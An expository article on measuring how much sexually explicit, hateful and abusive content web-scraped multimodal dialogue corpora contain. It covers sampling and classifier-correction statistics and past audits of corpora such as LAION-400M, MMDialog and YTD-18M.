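# Measuring sexually explicit, hateful and other harmful content in web-scraped multimodal dialogue training data

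## What the corpora contain and how harmful content in them is counted

A multimodal dialogue corpus is a collection of conversations whose turns come with images or video frames. Developers use these corpora to train models to talk about pictures and video. The largest contain a million or more conversations, too many for anyone to read, and come from social media and video sites, where some posts contain pornography or racial abuse. An audit estimates the prevalence of stated harmful categories in a dataset, meaning the true share of items that belong to each category. An item is whatever the auditors rate as one unit, such as a dialogue with its images.

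### Where the conversations come from

Some researchers build corpora by paying people to chat about pictures. For *Image-Grounded Conversations* (2017), crowdworkers waited in a virtual lobby to be paired, then one partner picked a photograph from a gallery and the two had a short conversation about it. This method yields clean data but not much of it. The 2017 corpus has about 4,000 dialogues, according to *MMDialog* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2022), and Image-Chat, a later corpus of the same type, has about 202,000. Since the makers choose the pictures and can refuse to pay for abuse, such corpora should contain little harmful material. They are also somewhat artificial. Feng and colleagues object that the picture often prompts what the workers write, while people in ordinary chats often write about something other than the picture.

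Some dialogue corpora draw on scripted films and television. OpenSubtitles, a collection of film subtitles, held over a billion words by the time of *A Survey of Available Corpora for Building Data-Driven Dialogue Systems* (2015), and *OpenViDial* (2020) pairs lines from films and series with their visual context. Film characters swear, threaten and undress, so these corpora contain some harmful content, but scriptwriters and studios decided what to include in the films and series.

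Hybrid corpora such as *DialogCC* (2022) combine written dialogue with web images. *DialogCC* takes five text-only dialogue sets written by crowdworkers and adds images from Conceptual Captions, a collection of nearly three million captioned images from the web. The text in such a corpus is tame, but the images can be as harmful as the web pages they came from.

Some corpora consist of social-media threads, which were not written for a dataset. A program collects posts with pictures or videos, follows the chain of replies and stores each chain as a dialogue. MMDialog, with over a million dialogues, was built this way. For *KwaiChat*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected comments under videos on the platform Kwai, with permission. They kept a top-level comment only if it had at least 500 likes and 200 direct replies, and a reply only if it had at least 50 likes. They also filtered out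 very short and duplicate replies, then used ChatGPT to remove conversations with harmful content. The finished corpus has 246,080 dialogues about 93,209 videos. Any prevalence of harmful content measured in it describes popular comments that passed a filter, which may be quite unlike Kwai comments in general.

Spoken video is the other big source. Dataset builders use speech recognition to turn the sound into text, split the unbroken transcript into turns with a language model, and align the turns with video frames. Han, Hessel and colleagues (2023) built YTD-18M from YouTube this way in *CHAMPAGNE*. *TikTalk* (2023), which presents a corpus of comments and replies under short videos, warns that the conversion can introduce inaccuracies. An auditor of a transcript corpus may therefore rate words that the speaker never said.

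Finally, companies and researchers log what people say to AI models. *VisionArena* (Chou, Dunlap and colleagues, 2024) is a public dataset of 230,000 conversations between users and vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text. The users had accepted terms that allow publication. Automatic detectors ended conversations with sexual, hateful or violent images, but the text check skipped direct chats with open-source models. Chou and colleagues acknowledge that some NSFW content ("not safe for work", mostly sexual images and text) may remain.

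Of these, only the social-media threads, the video transcripts and the pictures in hybrid corpora such as DialogCC are web-scraped in the usual sense. Collectors get logged chats through a service, though users can upload almost anything to it. The case for an audit is strongest for the scraped corpora, because nobody chose their items individually.

### Which content counts as harmful

Most schemes map onto five categories: sexually explicit content, hate speech, abuse, violence and "other". Hate speech attacks people, or encourages violence against them, because of race, religion, sex, sexual orientation or a similar trait. *Challenges and Considerations for the Creation of a Large Labelled Repository* (Solorio, Shafaei and colleagues, 2021), a white paper on labelling online video, proposes a similar definition. Abuse, or harassment, is an attack on a person that isn't based on such a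 trait. "Other" covers anything else the auditors object to, such as encouragement of self-harm.

Where a scheme draws the boundaries of a category matters more than what it calls the category. Two auditors can report very different prevalences for the same corpus if one counts topless beach photographs and the other counts only sex acts. Solorio and colleagues have separate labels for partial nudity, full nudity, implied sex and explicit sex, and they split violence into cartoon, fantasy, mild, intense and sexual kinds. They add that the line depends on culture, and they consider a severity scale as an alternative to yes-or-no labels. Some schemes also cover much more than others. Shi and colleagues told ChatGPT to remove fake news, unverified rumours and personal data along with hate and pornography, so a single "harmful" total from their filter would not be comparable with a count of explicit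 images.

Categories also overlap. In *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023), a text-only collection of a million chats with language models, OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged 54,427 conversations. It marked 33,968 as sexual, 21,167 as harassment, 9,499 as violence, 3,591 as hate and 863 as self-harm. These counts add up to 69,088, more than the number of flagged conversations, because one conversation can fall into several categories. Adding category percentages therefore overstates the total share of harmful content.

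In multimodal dialogue, text and images that are harmless separately can be hateful together. For example, a dialogue might open with the sentence "This street used to be so clean" above a photograph of a family, visibly from an ethnic minority, carrying boxes into a house. The sentence alone is a complaint about litter and the photograph just shows people moving in, but together they liken the family to dirt. With a picture of overflowing bins, the same sentence would be harmless. A program that checks the text and the image separately will miss the hateful meaning, as will an annotator who sees only one of them. The item counted therefore has to be the whole dialogue with its pictures.

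The measured share of harmful content also depends on whether images or dialogues are counted. If every dialogue has four images and 0.25% of all images are explicit, up to 1% of dialogues contain an explicit image.

### Rating a random sample

Auditors have two basic ways to estimate prevalence. They can ask people to rate a random sample, or run as many items as they like through a classifier, a program that scores each item for a category such as hate speech.

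Estimating the share of harmful items from a random sample is simple in principle. If annotators (people who label items, often paid crowdworkers) find $x$ harmful items in a random sample of $n$, the estimate is the sample proportion $\hat p = x/n$. Its precision depends on $n$ and hardly at all on the size of the corpus, so 1,000 randomly chosen dialogues give about as precise an estimate for a corpus of eighteen million dialogues as for a corpus of one million.

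The usual margin of error, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, behaves badly when the share is tiny. For 2 harmful items in 1,000 it runs from −0.08% to 0.48%, and a negative share is impossible. The Wilson interval avoids this. It collects every value of the true share that a statistical test would not reject in view of the sample, and its limits are

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

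with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. For the same 2 in 1,000 it runs from 0.05% to 0.73%. NIST's *Confidence intervals*, a page in the statistics handbook of the US standards institute, notes that the statisticians Agresti and Coull recommended the method for virtually all sample sizes and shares.

When harmful items are rare, even a good interval is wide relative to the estimate. Five harmful dialogues in 1,000 give an estimate of 0.5% and a Wilson interval from 0.21% to 1.17%, which is about 2,100 to 11,700 harmful dialogues in a corpus of a million. A margin of half a percentage point is as large as the estimate here, which is why *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) argues for setting the margin relative to the prevalence. Estimating a prevalence near 50% to within a fifth of its value takes about 100 items, while doing the same for a prevalence near 0.5% takes about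 19,000.

Sometimes the annotators find nothing. If the true share is $p$, the chance of seeing no harmful item in $n$ draws is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives roughly $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ for small $p$. This is the rule of three: no cases in $n$ items puts the 95% upper bound near $3/n$. A clean sample of 1,000 is thus compatible with a prevalence of 0.3%, or 3,000 harmful dialogues in a million. (The Wilson formula gives 0.38% for the same sample, since it is two-sided and leaves only 2.5% beyond its upper limit.)

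### Several annotators for each item

Annotators disagree, so auditors often collect several judgments about each item, a judgment being one annotator's answer. With $m$ annotators on each of $n$ items there are $nm$ judgments. It is tempting to put that larger number into the formulas above, but judgments about the same item resemble one another, and the interval would come out too narrow. A correction that goes back to the survey statistician Leslie Kish gives the effective sample size:

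$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in the answers that comes from differences between items rather than between annotators looking at the same item. The divisor is the design effect, and interval widths grow with its square root. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) calculates that a design effect of 1.5 widens a 95% interval by about 22.5%. With three annotators per item, a correlation of only 0.25 gives a design effect of 1.5.

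Suppose three annotators each rate 1,000 dialogues and 15 of the 3,000 judgments, or 0.5%, are "harmful". The interval then depends on the correlation:

| Correlation between judgments on the same item | Effective sample size | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.30% to 0.82% |
| 0.5 | 1,500 | 0.25% to 1.00% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.21% to 1.17% |

Higher agreement between annotators makes the effective sample smaller. If three annotators always agree, the second and third check the first but don't make the prevalence estimate more precise. However many annotators the auditors hire, the effective sample size cannot exceed $n/\rho$. Collecting one judgment on each of 3,000 dialogues gives a narrower interval than collecting three on each of 1,000, but it leaves individual mistakes unchecked.

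The right correlation depends on what is being estimated. In one experiment in *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026), the same 1,000 rows of data were equivalent to about 217 independent observations for estimating the median and about 621 for the 95th percentile. An audit likewise needs a separate correlation for each category, since annotators may well agree about nudity more often than about hate speech. Each correlation should also include the real difference between harmful and harmless items. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) removes the corresponding difference before computing a design effect, which is correct for studying how an AI judge errs when it answers the same question repeatedly. Removing it when estimating prevalence would make the sample look more informative than it is.

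### Letting a classifier count

Classifiers solve the problem of sample size and create another. Auditors choose a threshold, and the classifier flags each item whose score lies above it. The share of flagged items is the flag rate. It differs from the prevalence because the classifier misses some harmful items and flags some harmless ones. Recall, $r$, is the share of truly harmful items that it flags. The false-positive rate, $f$, is the share of harmless items that it flags by mistake. Raising the threshold lowers both. With prevalence $\pi$ the flag rate is

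$$F = \pi r + (1-\pi) f$$

Suppose a corpus of 100,000 dialogues has a prevalence of 0.5%, so 500 dialogues are harmful and 99,500 are harmless. A classifier with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1% would flag 400 of the harmful dialogues and 995 of the harmless ones. That makes 1,395 flags, a flag rate of about 1.4%, which is nearly three times the prevalence. Precision, the share of flagged dialogues that are harmful, would be 400 out of 1,395, or about 29%.

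False positives dominate because harmless items are so numerous. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the prevalence at which the two kinds of error cancel, which is $f/(f+1-r)$ in the notation used here. With the error rates above, this is 4.8%. The flag rate overstates any prevalence below 4.8% and understates any prevalence above it.

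If auditors know $r$ and $f$, they can work backwards. Multiplying out the equation gives $F = f + \pi(r-f)$, and therefore

$$\pi = \frac{F-f}{r-f}$$

In the example, this is (1.395% − 1%) / (80% − 1%), which returns the 0.5%. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) describes its properties. The correction cannot estimate prevalence when $r$ equals $f$, because the classifier then flags harmful and harmless items equally often and the flag rate carries no information. It can also return a negative prevalence, a sign that the assumed error rates do not fit the observed flags.

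For rare categories, the corrected prevalence depends heavily on the estimate of the false-positive rate, $f$. If the flag rate stays at 1.395% but the true false-positive rate is 1.2% instead of 1%, the prevalence drops to 0.25%. At 0.8%, it rises to 0.75%. Recall matters much less, and changing it from 80% to 70% or 90% changes the prevalence only to 0.57% or 0.44%. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe a system that measures prevalence daily at Pinterest. They monitor the false-positive rate at least as closely as recall for this reason. They calculate that at a prevalence of 0.1%, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags wrong.

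Both error rates have to come from somewhere, normally from a validation set in which people have labelled items that the classifier has also scored. With $N$ scored items, and with $m_0$ harmless and $m_1$ harmful items in the validation set, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

$$\frac{1}{(r-f)^2}\left[\frac{F(1-F)}{N}+\frac{(1-\pi)^2 f(1-f)}{m_0}+\frac{\pi^2 r(1-r)}{m_1}\right]$$

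Only the first term shrinks as the classifier scores more of the corpus. If a validation set holds 1,000 harmless items and the classifier wrongly flags 10 of them, the second term alone produces a standard error of 0.4 percentage points on an estimate of 0.5%, even if the classifier has scored every dialogue in the corpus. The third term contributes only about 0.03 points, even with just 100 harmful validation items. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend starting with a small pilot to decide how many labels of each type to collect. In audits of rare content, most of the labels should go to harmless items.

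The error rates must also carry over from the validation set to the corpus, a condition that Edwards and colleagues stress and that is easy to violate. A hate-speech classifier validated on short posts may have a very different false-positive rate on rambling video transcripts, and a shift of a few tenths of a percentage point is enough to spoil the result. The ChatGPT step in KwaiChat cut 743,728 dialogues to 391,036, a flag rate of 47%, but converting that rate to a prevalence would require ChatGPT's recall and false-positive rate on the same comments.

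When a classifier flags nothing, reweighting its flags cannot recover the true rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined AI judges that looked for failures in customer-transaction agents. On one set, the judge flagged no failures, and only human labels could show how many it had missed.

Auditors can also combine the two approaches by using the classifier to choose which items people review. Dobi and colleagues sample high-scoring items more often, then weight each sampled item to correct for this. They count views because Pinterest wants to know what its users saw, and they use a language model to label the items. A dataset auditor would normally count each item once. In a simplified version, a classifier sorts a million dialogues into 10,000 suspicious ones and 990,000 others, and annotators rate 500 from each group. They find 150 harmful dialogues among the suspicious ones and one among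 the rest. The estimate is 1% × 30% + 99% × 0.2%, or about 0.5%, and calculating it doesn't require the classifier's recall or false-positive rate. But the one harmful dialogue from the large group accounts for 40% of that estimate. If the annotators had found two there, the estimate would have been 0.7%. The Pinterest system checks for estimates that depend on a few heavily weighted items, and when a measured rise triggers an alert, specialists re-examine the most influential items before the rise is accepted as real.

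## First counts in chat logs and image collections, 2017 to 2021

In 2016 Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline after it posted racist slurs. *Ethical Challenges in Data-Driven Dialogue Systems* (Henderson, Sinha and colleagues, 2017) reports that Tay's training material had contained similar slurs. Henderson, Sinha and colleagues then used a classifier to count such content in four text corpora that researchers were using to train dialogue models: Twitter conversations, political discussions from Reddit, film dialogue, and support chats about the Ubuntu operating system.

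| Corpus | Flagged as hate speech | Flagged as offensive language |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 31,122 (0.63%) | 179,075 (3.63%) |
| Reddit Politics | 482,876 (2.38%) | 912,055 (4.50%) |
| Film dialogue | 2,020 (0.66%) | 6,953 (2.28%) |
| Ubuntu support chat | 503 (0.01%) | 4,661 (0.13%) |

Dividing the counts by the percentages gives totals of about 4.9 million items from Twitter, 20 million from Reddit, 305,000 from films and 3.6 million from Ubuntu chats. These samples are large enough to make sampling error negligible, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the classifier.

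### How far to trust the classifier

The classifier came from Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*. They collected about 25,000 tweets containing terms from a list of hate-speech vocabulary, and at least three crowdworkers labelled each tweet as hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, or neither. The classifier gives each text exactly one label, so the table's two columns don't overlap and can be added together. In total, it flagged 6.9% of Reddit Politics as hate speech or offensive. The crowdworkers tended to label racist and homophobic slurs as hateful but sexist ones as only offensive, so much of the misogyny in these corpora is probably in the right-hand column.

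On Davidson and colleagues' own tweets, the classifier's hate label had a precision of 44% and a recall of 61%, and the classifier put that label on about 2% of the harmless tweets. These error rates can't be right for Henderson's Twitter corpus, because the Rogan-Gladen correction would then turn its flag rate of 0.63% into a prevalence of −2.3%. The false-positive rate on that corpus must have been lower, probably because every harmless tweet in the validation data contained a word from the list (which included "bird" and "charlie"), whereas most ordinary tweets contain none and are easier to classify correctly. Nobody measured that rate, but if recall stayed at 61%, the true share of hate speech could be anything from zero to about 1%.

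In the Ubuntu chats, the classifier labelled advice to "kill a process" as hate speech. The phrase means to stop a running program, and it is common advice in technical support. Henderson and colleagues noticed these false flags and removed them with a script, leaving the 503 in the table. The error was probably easy to spot because support chats contain so little real hatred. A misread figure of speech in a political argument would be much harder to notice among 480,000 flags, and Henderson and colleagues report no such correction for the other three corpora. They inspected samples and thought the classifier worked relatively well, but recommended it only for a first characterisation of a dataset.

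Some of the comparisons still hold despite these problems. Reddit Politics has about 35 times the Ubuntu chats' rate of offensive language, and error rates would have to differ greatly between the two datasets to produce such a gap. The difference between 0.63% hate speech on Twitter and 0.66% in films is too small to be meaningful.

### From the data to the replies

Henderson and colleagues also tested whether models pick up this language. They trained two neural dialogue models of the time, HRED and VHRED, on the Twitter corpus and had them reply to messages held out from training. They then ran the same classifier over the replies, roughly 750,000 for each combination of model and method.

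| Source of the text | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter training data | 0.63% | 3.63% |
| HRED, random sampling | 0.65% | 4.06% |
| VHRED, random sampling | 0.47% | 3.60% |
| HRED, beam search | 0.01% | 0.21% |
| VHRED, beam search | 0.06% | 0.48% |

(The last figure may be a slip. The 3,010 flagged replies behind it would be 0.40% of 750,000.)

Random sampling and beam search are decoding methods, which turn a model's probabilities into text. A dialogue model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Random sampling picks the next token at random according to these probabilities, so a token with a probability of 3% is picked 3% of the time. Beam search tries to find the most probable reply as a whole. It keeps a fixed number of unfinished replies, extends each with every token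 in the vocabulary, scores the results and keeps the best, as *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) explains.

Suppose that after some message a model gives offensive replies a total probability of 4%, spread over thousands of insults with at most 0.01% each, and gives "I don't know" 2%. Random sampling will produce an offensive reply about once in 25 attempts. Beam search will normally return "I don't know", and it will do so on every attempt because it is deterministic.

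Dialogue models tend to give safe, commonplace replies whatever the input, as Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) observed in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*. *Recent Advances in Deep Learning Based Dialogue Systems* (2021), a survey, attributes this to beam search and to how often people write "I don't know" in the training data. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) found that beam search also made the language model GPT-2 produce bland text and get stuck repeating phrases. With pure sampling, the text drifted into nonsense, because tens of thousands of unlikely tokens together carry enough probability for the program to draw one fairly often. The paper's compromise, nucleus sampling, draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total.

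With random sampling, HRED and VHRED produced offensive text at about the same rate as their training data, so the low rates under beam search are not evidence that the models had failed to learn the insults. The same classifier scored both the tweets and the replies, so some of its errors should cancel out in the comparison, although it may make different errors on half-coherent sampled text than on real tweets. The experiment covers two small models and one corpus, and later experiments on model outputs are much broader.

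An average rate over many messages can also hide how a model responds to one particular message. In a separate privacy test, Henderson and colleagues added ten pairs of secret phrases to 10,000 exchanges from the Ubuntu corpus and trained a simple model on the mixture. When they entered the first phrase of a pair, the model returned the second almost every time, though the secrets made up less than 0.1% of the data. Secrets made of words from the chats were harder to extract. They did not repeat the test with hateful phrases, but the result gives reason to doubt that content is harmless just because it is rare.

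### Rules for chatbots that talk to the public

Amazon faced the problem with live users in the Alexa Prize, a university competition worth 2.5 million dollars. Owners of Alexa devices talked to student teams' chatbots for more than 40,000 hours in 2017. In *Conversational AI*, the organisers, Ram, Gabriel and colleagues (2018), distinguished six overlapping classes of inappropriate response: profanity, sexual responses, racially offensive responses, hate speech, insults, and violent responses such as threats or incitement. Profanity differs from the other classes because people can swear in a friendly way, without attacking anyone.

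Ram and colleagues distrusted the usual training data, which came from Reddit, Twitter and film subtitles. They wrote that its tone and content were often wrong for a chatbot, particularly when a line and its reply were taken out of context. For example, a home speaker shouldn't repeat a villain's threat from a thriller. In forum threads, several people also post in no fixed order, so it can be hard to tell who is answering whom. Some chatbots could repeat forum posts without being trained on them. One team's system, Alana, searched posts from popular Reddit forums for replies, according to *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems* (2018), a report on the next round of the competition.

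Filtering with a broad list of forbidden words flagged too many harmless replies, while a carefully chosen list missed too many bad ones. Ram and colleagues' trained classifiers caught 90% of profanity with an accuracy above 97%, 70% of racially offensive responses with an accuracy of 96%, and only 40% of insults with an accuracy of 93%. Unlike swearing, which is mostly a matter of vocabulary, an insult can consist entirely of polite words. The organisers also monitored the live conversations and switched off any chatbot that said something offensive until its team had dealt with the problem.

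The Alexa team also found that offensive language varies so widely between Reddit forums that a single figure for the site means little. Khatri, Hedayatnia and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Offensive Content in Open-domain Conversations using Two Stage Semi-supervision*, ranked more than 5,000 forums by the share of words that appeared on a blacklist of some 800 terms. The share was 9.70% in the worst forum, above 1% in only 144 forums, and below 0.2% in 2,802. These are shares of words, so they can't be compared with Henderson's shares of flagged items, but they show that the harmful content in a Reddit corpus depends heavily on which forums its makers choose.

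### One per cent of LAION-400M

LAION-400M, released in August 2021, lists about 414 million web images with their alt text, the short description attached to an image in a web page's code. It contains no dialogues, but hybrid corpora such as DialogCC draw on similar captioned web images. In the dataset's announcement, *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET*, Schuhmann (2021) put the NSFW share at under 1% and described this as low enough "to make this not an issue".

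That figure was based on a manual check of 3,456 samples, 12 of which were NSFW. If the samples were random, the estimated rate is 0.35%, with a Wilson interval of 0.20% to 0.61%, which supports the claim. Even so, a collection of this size would contain between 0.8 and 2.5 million NSFW images.

The dataset's automatic NSFW tag, which let users filter the images themselves, did much worse in the hand check. The tag relies on CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a picture and a text match. A program compares each image with a list of words such as "landscape", "selfie" and "porn". The image is tagged "NSFW" if the two best matches are both sexual words, "UNSURE" if only one is, and "UNLIKELY" if neither is. In the hand check, the automatic method flagged 77 samples, of which four were NSFW, and missed the other eight NSFW samples, for a precision of 5% and a recall of 33%. A few months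 later, Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) reported in *LAION-400M* that "less than 1%" of images were *detected* as NSFW, which is different from the share that are NSFW. The flag rate in the hand check was 2.2%, perhaps because it included images tagged "UNSURE".

In *Multimodal datasets*, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) typed ordinary words into the dataset's public search page, including "big", "small", "Asian", "Indian", "Nigerian", "aunty", "mummy" and "abuela", the Spanish word for grandmother. All of these returned images that clearly came from pornographic websites, including some that showed rape.

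However, the search page ranked its results with CLIP, so the search might have been at fault. Birhane and colleagues therefore checked the underlying list. They selected every entry whose caption contained a given word, then counted how many of those entries also had a suspicious term in the caption or web address. The terms were "porn", "hot", "adult", "xxxx", "sex", "rape" and a common swear word.

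| Word in the caption | Entries | With a suspicious term | Of these, tagged "UNLIKELY" to be NSFW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desi (South Asian) | 34,516 | 11,782 (34.1%) | 9,327 |
| Latina | 37,769 | 10,658 (28.2%) | 4,013 |
| Nun | 16,766 | 2,761 (16.4%) | 1,623 |

These rates are the shares of entries flagged by a crude keyword check. It counts an adult-size nun costume as a hit. Birhane and colleagues don't state whether a term had to be a whole word. If it didn't, every web address containing "photo" also counts, because "photo" contains "hot". The check misses pornographic images whose captions and addresses contain none of the terms. Birhane and colleagues called for far more sophisticated methods. Still, the gap is so wide that the main finding would hold even with many false hits. If nine out of ten hits for "desi" were false, 3.4% of the entries with that word would be pornographic, about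 ten times the share in the whole dataset.

Both sides can be right because the words are rare. The three words together account for some 89,000 entries, or 0.02% of the dataset. Even if all 25,201 suspicious entries were pornographic, they would contribute only 0.006 percentage points to the overall share. Bayes' rule gives the general relation:

$$P(\text{NSFW}\mid\text{word}) = \frac{P(\text{word}\mid\text{NSFW})\,P(\text{NSFW})}{P(\text{word})}$$

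A large share of a word's hits can be NSFW even when the overall share, $P(\text{NSFW})$, is tiny, provided the word is much more common in NSFW captions than in others. If we use the 0.35% from the hand check and assume that all the "desi" hits are genuine, the word would occur in 0.8% of NSFW captions and 0.0055% of the others, a ratio of about 150 to 1. Such ratios are plausible because people who upload images often write alt text to attract search engines, and pornographic sites fill theirs with words for ethnic groups and family members.

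The dataset's main filter may have made the problem worse. It kept a picture only if CLIP scored the similarity between the picture and its caption at 0.3 or higher. Birhane and colleagues tested it on a portrait of the astronaut Eileen Collins. A caption calling her an astronaut scored 0.28, and one calling her a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit scored 0.31, so only the second would have passed. They chose the example to illustrate the problem, and it doesn't show how often this happens. Later audits searched much larger collections, and LAION, the group behind the dataset, withdrew its successor, LAION-5B, after one of them found links to illegal images.

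The hand check was unlikely to reveal the problem with "desi". A random sample of 3,456 entries contains on average 0.3 captions with that word, so three out of four such samples would include none. To find out what content a word brings up, an auditor has to sample from the captions that contain it.

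## The human comparison of YTD-18M and MMDialog, 2022 to 2023

The audits of LAION-400M covered pictures and captions. In 2023 Han and colleagues had people rate whole conversations together with their pictures. They mainly wanted to compare their new corpus, YTD-18M, with MMDialog, then the largest dataset of dialogues with images. They drew 500 dialogues at random from each and paid crowdworkers to answer a page of questions about them, including one about unsafe content. The workers reported much less unsafe content in YTD-18M. The two corpora come from different platforms and were filtered differently, so the results are hard to interpret without knowing how each corpus was built.

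### MMDialog: reply chains around a picture

Feng and colleagues started by choosing 4,184 popular hashtags by hand as topics, such as #travel, #friends and #golf, each with at least 1,000 dialogues. They downloaded the posts from a large international social network, which they don't name, through its interface for academic researchers.

For each hashtag, a program collected the posts that carried it and kept those with at least one picture, which Feng and colleagues call anchors. From each anchor, the program followed the conversation up to the post that started it and down through the replies to the end. Suppose someone asks for holiday tips, a second person answers with a beach photograph tagged #travel, and a third asks where the beach is. The second post is the anchor, and the program also collects the other two. Only the anchor needs a hashtag, so the rest of the thread can be about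 anything.

Feng and colleagues wrote that the raw collection contained "invalid, noisy, and even harmful conversations". To clean it, they removed dialogues with explicit offensive words. They also removed dialogues with GIFs, videos or missing pictures, dialogues with fewer than three turns, and cases where people replied to themselves. In the remaining text, they deleted web addresses and user mentions, and turned emojis and hashtags into ordinary words.

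The removal of offensive words is the only step that deals with harm, and it applies only to text. Feng and colleagues don't give their word list or the number of dialogues it removed. The line "This street used to be so clean" above a picture of a minority family would pass the filter. They also don't describe checking the pictures for nudity or violence, so a pornographic photograph with a polite caption could stay in the corpus.

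The finished corpus has 1,079,117 dialogues and 1,531,341 different pictures. Dialogues average 4.56 turns and 2.59 pictures, so pictures appear about 2.8 million times in total, or nearly twice each on average. This is probably because a thread splits whenever two people reply to the same post. If each branch becomes a separate dialogue, they all contain the same opening picture, and one explicit photograph at the top of a busy thread makes many dialogues explicit. An audit that counts dialogues would then give a higher prevalence than one that counts different pictures.

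Feng and colleagues released MMDialog only to academic researchers, under strict terms, and in their paper they predict no "ethical problems or negative social consequences" from the research. The paper appeared at ACL 2023, which prints a checklist with each paper. Feng and colleagues gave no response to the item on what they did to check their data for offensive content. They had also answered no when asked whether they used or created scientific artefacts, although their main contribution is a dataset. Three volunteers did read 200 dialogues from the corpus, but only to score how satisfying a model's replies were.

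### YTD-18M: dialogue from YouTube transcripts

Han and colleagues had to construct their dialogues because YouTube videos don't come with scripts. They downloaded public videos with their titles and the transcripts generated by YouTube's speech recognition. They then discarded a video if a language detector gave its transcript less than an 80% probability of being English, if the picture hardly changed (as in a podcast over a still image), or if an image classifier found no objects in its thumbnail. This left 20 million videos.

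They then moved a 60-second window along each video to cut it into segments, dropped segments with fewer than 30 words, since these were unlikely to contain several turns of conversation, and applied the safety filter. At the end of this stage they had 18 million segments, fewer than one per video. Many YouTube videos run much longer than a minute, so most of the footage must have been lost along the way. Han and colleagues don't report how many segments each step removed, so the share the safety filter removed is unknown.

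The transcripts do not mark where one speaker stops and another starts. A transcript might run "did you lock the door yes twice are you sure", which has to be split into three turns and punctuated. GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of the time, could do this after seeing a few examples, but running it on millions of segments would have cost too much. Han and colleagues instead had it convert 40,000 transcripts and used the results to train a much smaller, 241-million-parameter model to do the same job. They excluded segments of more than 150 words because the small model couldn't handle long inputs. People often talk at about 150 words a minute, so this limit probably removed a good deal of fast speech, perhaps including some heated arguments.

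On conversions held back from training, the small model predicted 90.1% of tokens correctly. This was measured with teacher forcing, in which the model is given the correct preceding tokens even after it makes a mistake. In real use it continues from its own output, so an early error can lead to more errors. The figure also measures agreement with GPT-3's version of the conversation, which may differ from what the people in the video said. For an audit, even one wrong word matters if it adds or removes a slur.

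The last step matched the dialogue to the video. YouTube's transcript has time stamps but the rewritten dialogue has none, so a program aligned the words of the two texts using dynamic time warping, a method that matches two sequences in order while allowing either to stretch. This gave an approximate start time for each turn, and the program took the video frame from that moment. The result is a sequence in which each frame is followed by its turn of dialogue.

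A YTD-18M dialogue averages three turns and has about three still pictures from up to a minute of video, so an explicit shot in the middle of a long turn never enters the corpus. The dialogues are fairly close in length to MMDialog's. Multiplying average turns by average turn length gives about 59 tokens for YTD-18M and 72 for MMDialog, so a crowdworker had a similar amount to read and look at in either case.

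Han and colleagues released the videos' identifiers but not the videos, so deleting a video from YouTube also removes it from the dataset. This protects privacy, but anyone who repeats the audit later will draw from a smaller corpus, and the missing videos may not be typical of the rest.

### A safety filter that read transcripts

For the safety filter, Han and colleagues used the Rewire API, a commercial service that scores text for each of several kinds of harmful language. Bertie Vidgen and Paul Röttger, researchers from Oxford and the Alan Turing Institute, founded Rewire in London in 2021. Nine days before the YTD-18M paper appeared, the content moderation company ActiveFence (2023) announced that it had bought Rewire, whose products it described as models for harmful text. Rewire trained these models in rounds, generating examples that were difficult for the current model and then retraining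 on them.

Han and colleagues used the service's labels for abuse, hate and sexually explicit language. They left out its labels for profanity and violence because they had found them too inaccurate on video transcripts, though they give no error rates. Some of the errors may have been like those Henderson and colleagues found with "kill a process" in the Ubuntu chats. People who comment on video games often talk about killing and shooting, and a model given only the transcript can't use the video to distinguish this from talk of real violence.

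Three members of the team had used the same service a few months earlier for a text-only corpus, *SODA*. Kim, Hessel and colleagues (2022) had the language model GPT-3.5 write about 2.2 million everyday conversations and kept 1.5 million after filtering. The two projects set up the service very differently, as the table shows. Each project removed a text if its score exceeded the threshold for any label that project used.

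| Rewire label | Threshold for YTD-18M | Threshold for SODA |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse | 0.99534 | not used |
| Hate | 0.83790 | 0.5 |
| Sexually explicit | 0.99562 | 0.5 |
| Violence | not used | 0.5 |
| Profanity | not used | not used |

A conversation with a score of 0.9 for sexual content or 0.7 for hate would have been removed from SODA but kept in YTD-18M. A violent threat could stay in YTD-18M regardless of its violence score if its abuse and hate scores were low enough.

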